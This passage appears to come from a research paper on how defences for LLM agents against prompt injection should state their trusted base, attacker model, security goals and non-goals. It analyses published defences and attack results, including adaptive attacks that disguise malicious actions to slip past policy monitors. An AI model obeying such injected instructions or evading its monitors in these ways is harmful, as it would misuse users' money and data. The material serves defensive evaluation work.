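FORGE has the shortest list of trusted software but not the fewest dependencies. Its monitor also depends on an operating system, which Palumbo and colleagues address only indirectly, by excluding policies that would let an agent alter the policy or the state of running processes. They guarantee that an action the policy denies never runs, provided that the monitor sees every relevant action before it takes effect and receives accurate facts about it. The guarantee doesn't cover network traffic that bypasses the software libraries FORGE watches.

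Zhang and colleagues name the host functions that AGATE needs, such as the reliable delivery of approvals, and add that AGATE still depends on the host software they don't list. A reader can check each item on a long list like theirs, even though its length can look like a weakness. They say that AGATE shows its approach is feasible, without offering a guarantee like FORGE's, and they report where it failed. The position paper makes the broadest claim, but it describes how agents should be built and doesn't test a system of its own.

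Dehghantanha's survey appears to contradict itself about whether the model is trusted. It puts the model's weights and system prompt in the trusted computing base, but also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose outputs the system must check. It tells operators to assume that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

Trusting the weights is compatible with checking the model's output if trust means only that nobody has tampered with the file, since an untampered model can still follow instructions in a hostile email. Elsewhere the survey lists attackers who poison a model before anyone installs it, which fits this reading.

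But the survey defines the trusted base as the parts whose compromise undermines security, so whether the model's weights belong in it depends on the security property. Suppose the payment check works whatever the model outputs. A poisoned model can then do no more damage to the promise about payees than a hijacked one, so the weights don't belong in the trusted base for that promise. The survey also counts harmful text as a security concern. If only the model's training prevents it, the weights do belong in the trusted base for a promise that the assistant never writes such text, but that promise then relies on the output that the survey calls untrusted. The survey's position is therefore consistent as a general warning about tampering, but a defence paper that adopts it should say which promise depends on the weights. Otherwise the paper may needlessly exclude poisoned models from a claim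 that covers them.

### The assumption that the policy is correct

FORGE guarantees only that it enforces its policy, so it could meet that guarantee even with a policy that allowed every action. Palumbo and colleagues say explicitly that if the policy permits an unsafe action, the monitor will permit it too.

Writing the right policy may be the hardest part of the problem. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list its permissions once. An agent gets its task in a sentence, and the task may change as the agent works. A user who says "pay the invoices but don't share anything sensitive" hasn't defined "sensitive". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that the formal rules should allow exactly the actions that the user's instructions allow, in every situation the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the instructions are ambiguous, and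 an automatic check can be right only with some probability. The paper treats translating instructions into formal rules as an open research problem.

Research on ordinary access rules suggests how hard this is. In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) had a language model turn 372 written rules into code. A single prompt produced code that passed all their tests for 15.3% of the rules, and a pipeline with several checks raised this to 50.3%. Typical mistakes made a rule too permissive, such as giving every nurse a permission meant for "the assigned nurse". Even code that passed the tests may not match the full meaning of the original rule. The pass rates are probably optimistic for agents, since most would need policies for much less predictable tasks.

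Checking formal rules against the sentences they came from helps catch errors. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), a language model did this and caught 94.6% of 650 errors that the researchers had inserted. It missed about 35. Several of those may not have been real errors, but an attacker may need only one missed error.

A policy can also be too strict. Palumbo and colleagues ran two policies on FORGE, using the AgentDojo benchmark, GPT-4o and a setting that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. One policy blocks consequential actions once the agent has read anything untrusted. The other checks whether the user requested the action and where its details came from.

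| | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 14.1% | 83.7% |
| Block after untrusted content | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Check the request and the origin of details | 0.9% | 62.5% |

The attack figures for the two policies are almost the same, but the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under the second. A paper that reported only the attack figures and the name of the monitor would leave out the choice of policy, which was the decision that mattered most to users.

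The condition does less harm if readers can inspect it, so authors should publish the policy, say who wrote it and word the claim as "under this policy". *ToolGuardian* (2026), a paper on a rule-based defence for agents' tools, calls its rules an executable specification and says they do not prove that the policy is complete. It recommends testing policies with scenarios written by independent people, and deliberately damaging rules to check whether the tests detect the damage. The payment check's policy is easier to inspect because it is one short list that the user can read, and the check's claim is believable partly because it is so limited.

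### Version and configuration

The description of S ends with the exact system tested: the model's full version name, the agent software, the tools and their permissions, and the defence with all its settings. If the defence uses its own language model, the description should give that model's version too.

Narisetty and colleagues, for example, name the model they used, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its randomness setting, the software that ran it and the amount of text it could take in. They also disclose that their copy of Progent allowed a language model to widen the policy during a task after reading tool results. Progent's developers had used GPT-4o for this, whereas Narisetty and colleagues used the small Qwen model. In this configuration, the policy depends on a model that reads text an attacker may control. Few readers would have guessed this if they had been told only that Progent was tested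 with default settings, although that would have been true.

A defence can also do different things on different platforms. Zhang and colleagues tested AGATE on two agent programs, DeepSeek Harness and OpenCode. It could block tool calls on DeepSeek Harness but only record them on OpenCode. The tool calls the researchers were watching for occurred in 2 of the 12 business scenarios on DeepSeek Harness and in all 12 on OpenCode. They warn that this difference doesn't measure the benefit of blocking, since the two programs differ in other ways. The paper also describes features that were not part of the evaluated results, such as decoding disguised text before checking it. Anyone making a claim about AGATE therefore has to state which program it ran on and which features were switched on.

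## Describing the attacker

The claim about the payment check covers anyone who can send the user email. A reader learns who the attackers are, but not how many emails they may send, whether they see what the assistant does with those emails, or whether they have a copy of the assistant to practise on. A full description of A, the class of attackers, has eight fields: the attacker's goal, the channel they can write to, how much of its content they control, what they know about the model and the defence, what feedback they receive, how many tries they get, how much computing power they have, and whether they adapt their attack to the defence.

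Even careful papers leave out some details about the attacker. Narisetty and colleagues describe an attacker who controls at least one untrusted channel, knows the design and the defence, and can keep refining his text. They set no limit on the number of attempts and don't state what he sees between attempts. One team could test a defence with ten queries and another with a million, and both could say they had followed this threat model.

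### Goal, channel and control of the content

The attacker's goal should be an outcome that someone can check, such as a payment to a particular account. If a paper says only that the attacker wants to hijack the agent, readers can't tell whether an attack failed because of the defence or because the agent could never have done what the attacker wanted.

Narisetty and colleagues found a related problem with AgentDojo's office tasks. Attacks on their small Qwen model succeeded in 0% of those cases, even with no defence. They checked the test and found that the injected text did reach the model, which ignored it and answered the user's question. When they asked the agent directly to carry out the six attacker goals, it could achieve only three. On the Slack tasks, where the agent was already posting messages for the user, attacks on the undefended agent succeeded 58.3% of the time. A defence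 tested only on the office tasks would therefore have got a perfect score even if it was switched off. Running the same attacks without the defence reveals this problem, and asking the agent directly for each goal shows which ones it could not have achieved anyway.

The channel matters at least as much. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Both tests were run without extra safeguards. If a paper reports "attacks on Claude Opus 4.6" without naming the channel, readers can't tell which of these settings it means.

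Authors often forget to state how much of the channel the attacker controls. A stranger who emails the user controls the subject and body of his own message, but not the other messages in the inbox or where his appears among them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, which presents the RETA defence, lets its attacker replace whole tool results with text of his choice. In the email assistant, he could forge an entire inbox, including a note from the user's accountant confirming the fraudulent invoice. An attack that relies on the forged note may fail in a real inbox, and readers can't anticipate this unless the paper states which text the attacker can write.

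The agent also has to encounter the attacker's text. In a browser test of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and counted successes as a share of the attacks that the model encountered. The rate was 8.0% for the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. Anthropic used this denominator because models navigate differently and so encounter different numbers of injections. The 1.4% is therefore the chance that the agent obeys an injection it has encountered, not the chance that an attack succeeds during an hour of browsing. Readers could not have told which of these it was if Anthropic had left out the denominator.

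### Knowledge, access and feedback

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to the model under attack:

| Access | What the attacker can do and see |
|---|---|
| White-box | Read the model's architecture and parameters, observe its internal states, and compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output |
| Black-box with scores | Send any input and see the scores or probabilities the model gives to each possible word or label, but no parameters or gradients |
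| Black-box with outputs only | Send any input and see only the final text or label |

The levels of access differ in how much an attacker learns from a failed attempt. An attacker who sees scores can tell that one wording brought the model closer to obeying than another, even though both failed, while one who sees only outputs gets two refusals. If a paper reports that attacks failed but not which access the attacker had, readers can't tell whether the defence would stop an attacker who has the weights, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model does.

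"Black-box" also has an older meaning. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the literature calls an attacker white-box if he knows everything, black-box if he knows nothing, and gray-box in between. The attacker in the RETA paper knows every technical detail of the defence except secret credentials, yet the paper calls his attacks black-box because he learns only by watching how the agent behaves. That fits the table above but contradicts the older usage. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest dropping the colour terms because some people may find them offensive. The double meaning is another reason to write out what the attacker has.

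The RETA paper doesn't make clear whether the weights of RETA, a trained model, count as a technical detail. If they do, the threat model includes attackers who compute gradients, but the paper's six adaptive attacks are all black-box and don't test this case. The exception for credentials follows Kerckhoffs's principle, but it also needs precise wording, because a defender could stretch "credentials" to cover a hidden prompt like MELON's. A paper should name each secret and say what happens to its claim if the secret leaks.

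Feedback is a separate field because an attacker can know a system thoroughly and still be unable to see what it does. Apruzzese and colleagues describe "invisible" systems, whose ordinary users may not know whether, when or why the system reacted to them. Any effect they do notice may come late or be caused by another system. Someone who emails the payment assistant has this problem, since the first sign of success may be money in his account. But he can also set up his own assistant with the same software and watch every tool call. A 10% success rate implies a very different risk if the attacker got no feedback than if he read the agent's reasoning after every try, so a paper should state what the attacker sees at the real target and what he sees on a practice copy.

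### Tries, computing power and adaptation

An attempt budget means little unless the paper defines an attempt. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG, a well-known gradient attack, takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to produce a string of only 20 tokens, the word fragments that models process. The attacker makes 256,000 queries to prepare what the victim would receive as one email. A paper that counts only the attacks that reach the target could describe this as a single attempt, so it is useful to report the number of preparation queries as well.

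Nasr and colleagues, who gave their attackers ample computing power, accept that some defences, like encryption, are secure because breaking them takes more computation than anyone can carry out. They don't accept this argument for a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours. If a paper doesn't state how much computing power the attacker had, a failed attack may only mean that the researchers stopped early. A small team can't always use more computing power, but it can report how much it used.

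The last field is adaptation. In the RETA paper, a static attacker writes his injection before the agent starts work and never queries the target. An adaptive attacker plants an injection, observes what the agent does and revises the text. The paper compares the two against seven defences on a small Qwen model, using the most successful attack of each kind for each defence. The average success rate was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a Llama model the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Some of the difference may come from the choice of 40 vulnerable cases for the adaptive attacks.

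An author who calls an attacker "adaptive" should also say what it adapted to. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports coding tests with Shade, an attack tool from the security firm Gray Swan. Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts on Opus 5 and 7.03% on the older Opus 4.8, both with extended thinking. If Opus 4.8 was among the models Shade practised on, some of that difference is due to that practice. Readers can consider this possibility only because Anthropic described how the attacker was prepared.

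An adaptive attack can be weaker than a static one. Narisetty and colleagues disguised the malicious action as a routine step so that the language model that updates Progent's rules would permit it. They suspect the disguise also made the instruction less forceful to the agent. On the Slack tasks, the success rate fell from 10.8% with the static attack to 4.2% with the adaptive one, while on the banking tasks it rose from 1.9% to 3.7%. An attacker who knew both attacks could use the better one for each application, which would raise the average success rate from the reported 2.6% to at least 4.8%.

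### The chance of success in repeated tries

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and that the outcome of one try doesn't affect the next. A single try fails with probability 1 − p, so k tries all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is

P(k) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A set of results from 2025 departs from this formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks from a Gray Swan benchmark got through 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. With p = 0.047, the formula predicts about 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, and 99% for a hundred, which is far too high.

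Narisetty and colleagues mislabel these figures as results for coding agents attacked with Shade. For that test, Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 gives 0.3% at one attempt and 10.0% at 200, with extended thinking. The series with one, ten and a hundred attempts comes from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark, which tests agents that use tools. Gray Swan took the attacks from a contest among expert attackers and kept those that worked on several models. The attacker with a hundred tries therefore draws on a fixed collection and doesn't adapt to Opus 4.5. Anthropic published one ART chart for indirect injections and another that adds direct injections and jailbreaks, so anyone who reuses the series should check which chart it comes from.

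The formula assumes that every case is equally easy to attack. If case i has its own probability pᵢ, the expected share of the n cases that fall within k tries is

(1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

The average success rate after k tries is never higher than the formula's prediction for the average p, and it is lower whenever the cases differ and k is more than one, because extra tries are wasted on cases where the attack has already succeeded or never will. For example, if 37% of cases are immune and each try has a 7.5% chance of success in the rest, the average success rate is 4.7% for one try, about 34% for ten and 63% for a hundred. This invented mixture matches all three reported figures to within a percentage point.

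That doesn't establish that 37% of the cases are immune, because other mixtures would fit too. Similar attacks may also fail together, because if one text doesn't work on a case, a near copy probably won't either. But three points that fit a ceiling of 63% can't support a common reading of the figures, which Narisetty and colleagues express as a failure probability that "climbs toward certainty under repetition".

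By 2026, Anthropic's models were scoring so well on ART that the company retired it. The Opus 5 card uses the newer Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which has 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. The table compares the formula with results from both cards and with VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6. The models ran without extra safeguards, though OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol may have had some. For the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 tests with 200 tries, the success rate per try is an average over all attempts.

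| Model and test | Success per try | Tries | At least one success, reported | At least one success, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, ART | 4.7% | 100 | 63.0% | 99% |
| Opus 4.5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 10.0% | 45% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |
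| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | 57.5% (23 of 40 scenarios) | Over 99.9% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% (13 of 40) | 67% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 7.1% (1 of 14) | 66% |

The formula's prediction is too high in every row, though for Opus 5 on the IPI benchmark the difference is small and the 0.2% is heavily rounded. In the last row, the attacker made 2,800 attempts and about 15 succeeded, all in the same scenario. Some of that clustering could come from the attacker reusing a text that worked. Still, no attempt succeeded in the other 13 scenarios, with 200 attempts in each, and an operator would want to know which kind of scenario their own assistant resembles.

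An author who leaves out the budget or the counting method can therefore choose between very different figures. For Opus 4.8 in coding, 7% of attacks succeed, but attacks succeed in 57.5% of scenarios. A paper needs to report both figures because the formula can't convert one into the other. The formula also doesn't give an upper limit on what repetition achieves, because it assumes a constant chance of success, while an attacker who learns from each failure has a higher chance on the next try.

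### How realistic the attacker should be

Researchers disagree about how much to put in these fields. In 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues argued for realism, mostly with examples of spam filters, phishing detectors and similar systems. They said that real attackers of such systems guess, use simple tricks and often bypass the model altogether, while researchers publish elaborate attacks on the model itself. They found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and 80% of those papers ran their experiments on benchmarks.

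The paper's main argument is economic. Anyone with enough resources can break any system, so a defence should raise the attacker's costs, and a threat model should state those costs. The paper quotes the head of AI at Sophos, a security company, who said that the expensive part is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no obvious common marks, not computing a deceptive input.

Nasr and colleagues reply that evaluations should assume a worst-case attacker. An evaluation should measure the strength of the defence, and if the attacker lacks knowledge or computing power, the result partly measures those limits. A claim about today's typical attacker also goes out of date when attackers improve, and once an expert has published a working attack, a novice can copy it. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that nobody can rule out powerful attackers turning to these models later.

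A realistic attacker on an AI agent, such as an email assistant, isn't necessarily a weak one. Nasr and colleagues call gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend attacks that work directly on the text. Their most successful attackers were people writing ordinary sentences, which someone with no technical training can also do.

In 2026, researchers have continued to debate how much of the agent's environment the attacker controls. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train an agent on explanations of its own mistakes under attack. They object to earlier work that lets the attacker change the environment freely, because this overstates what attackers can do and doesn't reflect how a defence performs in practice. The RETA attacker, who can replace whole tool results, is the sort they object to. Their own attacker has access only to "realistic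 attack surfaces".

Their objection is reasonable, but their threat model doesn't list the realistic surfaces. A reader can't tell whether the paper's claim covers a forged calendar entry or a poisoned file name. If someone later breaks the defence through one of these, the authors could call the surface unrealistic after the fact. The results look good. On AgentDojo, training cut the attack success rate of a Llama model from 7.59% to 1.26%. Against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning on a simpler benchmark, the rate stayed below 20%, while MetaSecAlign's exceeded 60%. With a list of surfaces, readers would know where to expect similar figures.

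A stronger attacker makes a defence paper's claim harder to support but more useful if it holds, because the class A then includes the weaker attackers as well. In an attack paper, every extra power makes success easier and the result less alarming, so the complaint that an attacker is unrealistic carries most weight there. A defence paper has one good reason to limit the attacker's control, which is that some promises are impossible to keep otherwise. For example, if the attacker can rewrite every tool result, no defence can keep the assistant from misreporting the user's bank balance, because the assistant never receives the true figure.

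Authors rarely need to limit what the attacker knows, because a security guarantee is usually still possible when he knows the defence. They can follow Kerckhoffs in assuming a fully informed attacker, and argue instead about which text he can write.

Anthropic's Opus 5 card calls its threat model "deliberately permissive" because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets many attempts at each. It then explains that real attackers usually have neither advantage, since they don't know the target's set-up and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a sensible approach. It gives readers the result of a hard test and a reason to expect better results in practice, and readers who reject that reason can still use the test result.

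As Anthropic points out, a single injection on a public web page can reach any agent that reads it, so the attacker doesn't need to try the same victim twice. If each try succeeds 0.2% of the time, a page that 10,000 agents read would hijack about 20 of them. A threat model for a browsing agent should therefore give the number of victims as well as the number of tries against each.

### A weak attacker can be a legitimate choice

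Shire and Kim (2026) chose a much weaker attacker for *PIDS-Bench*, their benchmark for injection detectors, and said so. The attacker draws from a fixed set of texts based on six strategies and gets no feedback. The attacker succeeds if the detector lets a text through. The benchmark does not test whether the model behind the detector would then obey the text. It also excludes multi-turn conversations, languages other than English and adaptive attackers.

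This would be a poor basis for calling a detector secure, but the paper's main finding is about harmless text, which no attacker writes. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, and its maximum is 1). It also wrongly blocked about a third of a set of harmless prompts on security-related subjects, taken from public collections. Shire and Kim then tried every possible threshold for the three detectors they had trained. None could reach an F1 score of 0.95 while blocking 10% or fewer of these prompts. The lowest share any of them blocked while reaching that score was roughly 23%, and testing against a stronger attacker wouldn't lower that figure.

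A weak attacker's successes are also evidence about stronger attackers. One detector caught only 43.5% of the attacks when they appeared in text about code. An attacker who can choose from the same texts and also adapt will get past that detector at least as often. But a weak attacker's failures don't show that a stronger one would fail, so the F1 score of 0.98 can't support a claim about attackers who rewrite their attacks until one gets through. Shire and Kim make no such claim. They also warn that they built the harmless prompts to provoke false alarms, so the false alarm rate of one third is not an estimate of how often the detector would block legitimate users in practice.

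A developer with little money can test a payment assistant's spam filter on 500 injections from last year and report how many it stops, as long as he describes the attacker as someone who reuses old texts and limits the claim to that attacker. He would mislead readers if he wrote "robust to prompt injection" in the abstract and mentioned the fixed list only in an appendix.

### Whether the attacker needs the agent

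An attack paper must also show that its attacker could not reach the goal by simpler means, without the agent. To check this, authors can list everything the attacker can do at the start and look for a simpler route that doesn't use the agent.

Suppose a paper describes an attacker who has the user's email password and plants an injection that makes the assistant forward confidential files. The injection gains him nothing if the files are attached to messages in the inbox, because he can already read those with the password. It does give him new access if the files are on a drive that the assistant can reach but the password doesn't open. The paper's contribution is this added access, and the threat model should describe it that way.

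The test also applies to cost. An attacker who may send the user 800 emails could use them all to tune one injection, or send 800 ordinary fake invoices and wait for the user to pay one by mistake. Apruzzese and colleagues expect real criminals to choose whichever is cheaper, and their examples suggest that the cheaper method often doesn't target the model. An attack paper is more convincing if it compares the injection with ordinary fraud on the same budget.

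A paper that fails the test may still be useful. A white-box attack on a company's secret model assumes that the attacker has stolen the model, which may be worth more to them than any payment they could hijack, so the attack is a poor prediction of what criminals will do. But it may reveal a weakness that others can later exploit with less access. The paper can present the attack as a study of that weakness, without claiming that the product's users are in danger.

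## Stating security goals and non-goals

After describing its system, the parts it trusts and the attacker, a team must also state what it promises (its security goals) and what it leaves out (its non-goals). The developers of the payment check could write that it "prevents prompt injection" or that no payment to an unlisted recipient executes. The second claim is narrower, but a tester knows what would prove it false.

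### Writing a goal that can turn out false

The phrase "prevents prompt injection" doesn't specify whether the model must ignore an attacker's instructions or whether blocking the resulting actions is enough. If a fraudulent invoice gets the email assistant's model to request a payment and the check blocks it, the attacker and the team could both claim success.

A security goal has to name the asset, the forbidden event and the point at which the event counts as having happened. For example, the asset could be the user's money, and the forbidden event could be a payment to an account that isn't on the approved list. The payment counts as having happened as soon as the software sends the request to the payment service. A tester can then look for violations by checking a log of outgoing requests against the list.

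The word "payment" also needs a definition. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the tools in the AgentDojo benchmark, three of which can move money. One sends it, one schedules a payment, and one changes a scheduled payment. If the payment check covers only the tool that sends money, an attacker can redirect next month's rent by changing a scheduled payment. The goal should cover all three tools and treat a scheduled payment as made when the assistant schedules or changes it, because the check may not be able to stop it when the bank pays it out.

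Whether an evaluation counts detections or the effects of attacks can change its result. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) presents a defence that intercepts a coding agent's requests to the operating system and uses a language model to judge the doubtful ones. The paper compares it with AgentSentinel, which examines events after they occur and kills the process responsible. In one test, AgentSentinel correctly flagged a malicious tool's deletion of a system file, but the file was already gone. Across 340 attacks, 24 took full effect even though AgentSentinel killed the process. Someone counting detections would credit AgentSentinel with all 24, but the paper counts effects, such as a changed file or a request that reached the attacker's server.

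In *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) present PFI, a defence that keeps untrusted data away from the part of the agent that has the user's permissions and alerts the user before such data is used in a sensitive action. They count an attack as unsuccessful if the agent raised an alert, since the user may decide not to proceed. By this measure, attacks succeeded on 0% of tasks with every model they tested. PFI also raised an average of 1.49 alerts per task on AgentDojo, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users may approve alerts blindly. Their results support the claim that untrusted data doesn't reach a sensitive tool without an alert or the user's prior approval, but they don't show how often tired users would let the data through.

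Some qualifiers make a goal impossible to refute. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes software that sits between a model and its tools and decides which tool calls may run. The paper says this software should preserve the confidentiality, integrity and availability of files, passwords and other assets "to the extent possible under the host's policy". If the agent leaks a password, Jin and colleagues can reply that preventing the leak wasn't possible. But they also state a requirement that a tester can check. For every tool call that runs, the log must contain a permission decision, a start event and an end event, in that order. A single call that ran without an earlier permission decision would refute it.

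*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) gives another checkable rule. If an agent system crashes after sending a request to an outside service but before learning the outcome, it must not blindly resend the request when it restarts. For the email assistant, this would mean not paying the same invoice twice. A tester can check this by stopping the software between the payment request and the reply.

A security goal also needs a goal for useful work, because an assistant can meet a security goal by doing nothing. Joos and Pradel state both goals, and one of their experiments shows why both are needed. They removed the language model that judges doubtful requests and refused everything their fixed rules didn't allow. No attack succeeded, but the share of coding tasks that the agent completed when not under attack fell from 72.94% to 8.24%.

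### What FIDES promises

FIDES, the defence that Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, defines exactly what it protects, which is much less than "prompt injection" covers. It labels each piece of data according to whether an untrusted person could have written it and who may read it. Combined data keeps the restrictions of all its sources. For example, if Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

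In FIDES, ordinary code checks the labels on data before a tool call runs. An integrity rule allows a consequential action only if it is based on trusted data, and a confidentiality rule allows the agent to send data only to people permitted to read all of it. FIDES also stores untrusted text in variables, which the model can pass to a tool without the text entering its context.

The confidentiality property that this kind of tracking can enforce is explicit secrecy. Take two possible states of the user's data, d₁ and d₂, that differ only in their secrets, so that an outsider can't tell them apart. Fix a sequence of tool calls and let g be its effect on the data. Explicit secrecy requires

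d₁ ≈ d₂ ⇒ g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

where ≈ means that two states agree on everything the outsider can see. The same calls must leave the same visible traces whatever the secrets are. An agent that copies the user's bank balance into a public message breaks this rule, because a different balance would produce a different message.

The definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, but a secret can also influence which calls the agent makes. Suppose the user tells the assistant to check the balance and, if it is below €1,000, to open a lender's public web page. The request to the lender contains no account data, but anyone who knows the instruction and sees the visit learns that the balance is below €1,000. This is an implicit information flow, which explicit secrecy permits.

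A stronger property, non-interference, would rule out implicit flows too. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive, because the agent could hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects after reading something secret. An email assistant that had read a confidential message could no longer write to anyone outside. Costa and colleagues also leave out side channels, such as the timing of calls and the length of network packets.

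In the AgentDojo tests, the version of the integrity rule that governed payments checked what had led the agent to make the call but not where the details of the call came from. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file, and a stranger has changed the account number in that file. The tested rule allows this payment because the decision to pay is trusted, since it rests on the user's request, and the agent can pass the account number along in a variable. Costa and colleagues point out that a stricter policy can require trusted details as well. Without it, FIDES would block a stranger's instruction to make a payment the user never asked for, but it wouldn't meet the goal of the payment check.

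FIDES also doesn't protect against injections that only change what the agent tells the user. For example, one AgentDojo attack makes a travel assistant recommend a particular place as "incredibly gorgeous". Costa and colleagues exclude such attacks because they neither change the agent's actions nor leak data, and because blocking all untrusted text could make the agent much less useful. The text also keeps its untrusted label, so an app could mark it on screen.

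This exclusion affects how the researchers count attacks. With the rules switched on, AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES and 14 against a simpler agent that never looks inside its variables. After checking by hand, the researchers reduced both counts to zero. They corrected an error by removing cases that AgentDojo had counted even though the rules had blocked the call. They also removed actions that the rules permit, such as creating a calendar event with no guests, and changes to text alone. In those cases the attacker achieved the goal set in the benchmark, but nothing that FIDES forbids.

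The researchers report both counts, so a reader who worries about false recommendations can use the higher one. But the introduction says that FIDES, with appropriate policies, "stops all prompt injection attacks in the benchmark suite", which is true only under their narrower definition of an attack. The labels also helped FIDES get this result, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. An operator labelling a real inbox has no such list of where attacks will appear.

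### Kinds of non-goals

A false recommendation is harmful even though the agent takes no forbidden action. Defences that control tool calls often leave such harms out of scope because they involve no improper call. Joos and Pradel similarly exclude departures from the task that do no direct harm, such as a poor code change. Such exclusions matter most where people act on what the agent tells them. For example, a user who is falsely told that an invoice is overdue may approve the payee and pay the invoice.

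Attacks on the trusted computing base are the most common exclusion and usually the easiest to justify. Jin and colleagues don't defend against someone who has taken over the host computer, its kernel or the account the agent runs under. Such an attacker could switch the defence off.

Other exclusions concern people or companies that the defence can't control. Zhang doesn't claim to stop a trusted recipient from forwarding data, and Jin and colleagues can't guarantee that an outside service will behave properly after the agent sends it a permitted request. Joos and Pradel leave out attackers who don't use the agent, such as those who attack the web's encrypted connections.

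Availability means that the system keeps working at a reasonable cost. Kim and colleagues exclude denial of service, in which an attacker stops the system from working. Costa and colleagues mention attackers who make an agent take needless steps or call expensive tools. Neither of their two rules forbids this, but they don't list it as an exclusion, so readers have to infer that it is out of scope.

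Attacks during training usually need a different attacker, one who can alter the training data. Jin and colleagues exclude them in half a sentence. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, explain more fully why they exclude a related problem, a model that reveals its training data to users. They argue that hiding this data from users conflicts with making the model useful. They would instead remove private data before training, or let only authorized people use a model trained on it. This is a good way to exclude a problem because readers learn why the defence can't solve it and who should.

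Finally, information can leak through side channels or through the agent's text. FIDES normally checks its rules only before tool calls and treats replies to the user as harmless, although Costa and colleagues say a developer can move the check to cover replies. This would be necessary against attacks like the invisible image in ChatGPT's Mac app, where displaying a reply was enough to send data out.

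### Four published lists

The table compares the exclusions in four papers, three from 2026 and one, on PFI, from 2025.

| System | What the authors exclude | Reason they give |
|---|---|---|
| AgentBouncer | Manipulation of the model itself; departures from the task without direct harm, such as a poor code change or an unnecessary request to the model; attacks that don't use the agent | The defence targets harmful effects, not the model; no reason for the other items |
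| Agentao | A formal proof of safety; a compromised host; training-time attacks; copying the model through its answers; jailbreaks in general; misbehaviour by outside services after a permitted request | The aim is narrower: less authority for the model, visible risks and good records; no reason for each item |
| Agent libOS | Hostile text that changes the model's plan; forwarding by a trusted recipient; encryption of stored data; a sandbox at the level of the operating system; reversal of irreversible effects; a public interface for remote administration | A refused action shows only that the system refused that action; no reason for each item |
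| PFI | Leakage of the model; hallucination; denial of service; supply-chain attacks | "Orthogonal defenses" can deal with them, with three citations |

Some entries in the table are not non-goals in the sense of attacks or harms that a paper excludes. The lack of a formal proof is a limitation of the evidence for Agentao, and remote administration is a feature that Agent libOS doesn't offer. Joos and Pradel discuss an important gap under limitations, so someone who reads only their non-goals would miss it. If an attacker gets the agent to write code that does damage only when another program runs it later, AgentBouncer may detect nothing unsafe.

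None of the four lists mentions side channels. Most readers will guess that side channels are out of scope, but they wouldn't have to guess if each list included a sentence like the one in the FIDES paper.

### Telling a fair exclusion from an evasive one

Three questions help to judge an exclusion. Could the same attacker switch to the excluded route with no extra effort? Does the title or abstract claim protection that the exclusion removes? If the paper leaves the problem to another defence, does that defence exist?

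AgentBouncer's exclusion of attacks on encrypted connections is fair. Someone who can plant text in a bug report can't break web encryption, and nobody expects a coding agent's defence to prevent it. The exclusion of poor code changes is more troubling. The same attacker could tell the agent to weaken a password check in the code it is fixing as easily as he could tell it to delete files. The agent is supposed to edit that code, so the request to write the file looks normal, and AgentBouncer's judge may not see what the agent writes. Joos and Pradel report this problem with attacks that add malicious code to a settings file, and 5 of 20 such attacks succeeded.

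Whether the weakened password check falls under the exclusion depends on what "directly causing harm" means. The abstract says that AgentBouncer "prevents SE agents from performing malicious actions" (SE means software engineering), and most people would call planting a security hole a malicious action. The test set doesn't settle the question. Joos and Pradel started from 25 categories of risky code and dropped eight that they couldn't turn into attacks on the computer, such as missing default cases in code. That choice fits the goal of protecting the computer, which is what the rest of the abstract describes. They could fix the mismatch by promising to block harmful operations during the run and naming code review as the existing, though imperfect, safeguard for the code the agent writes.

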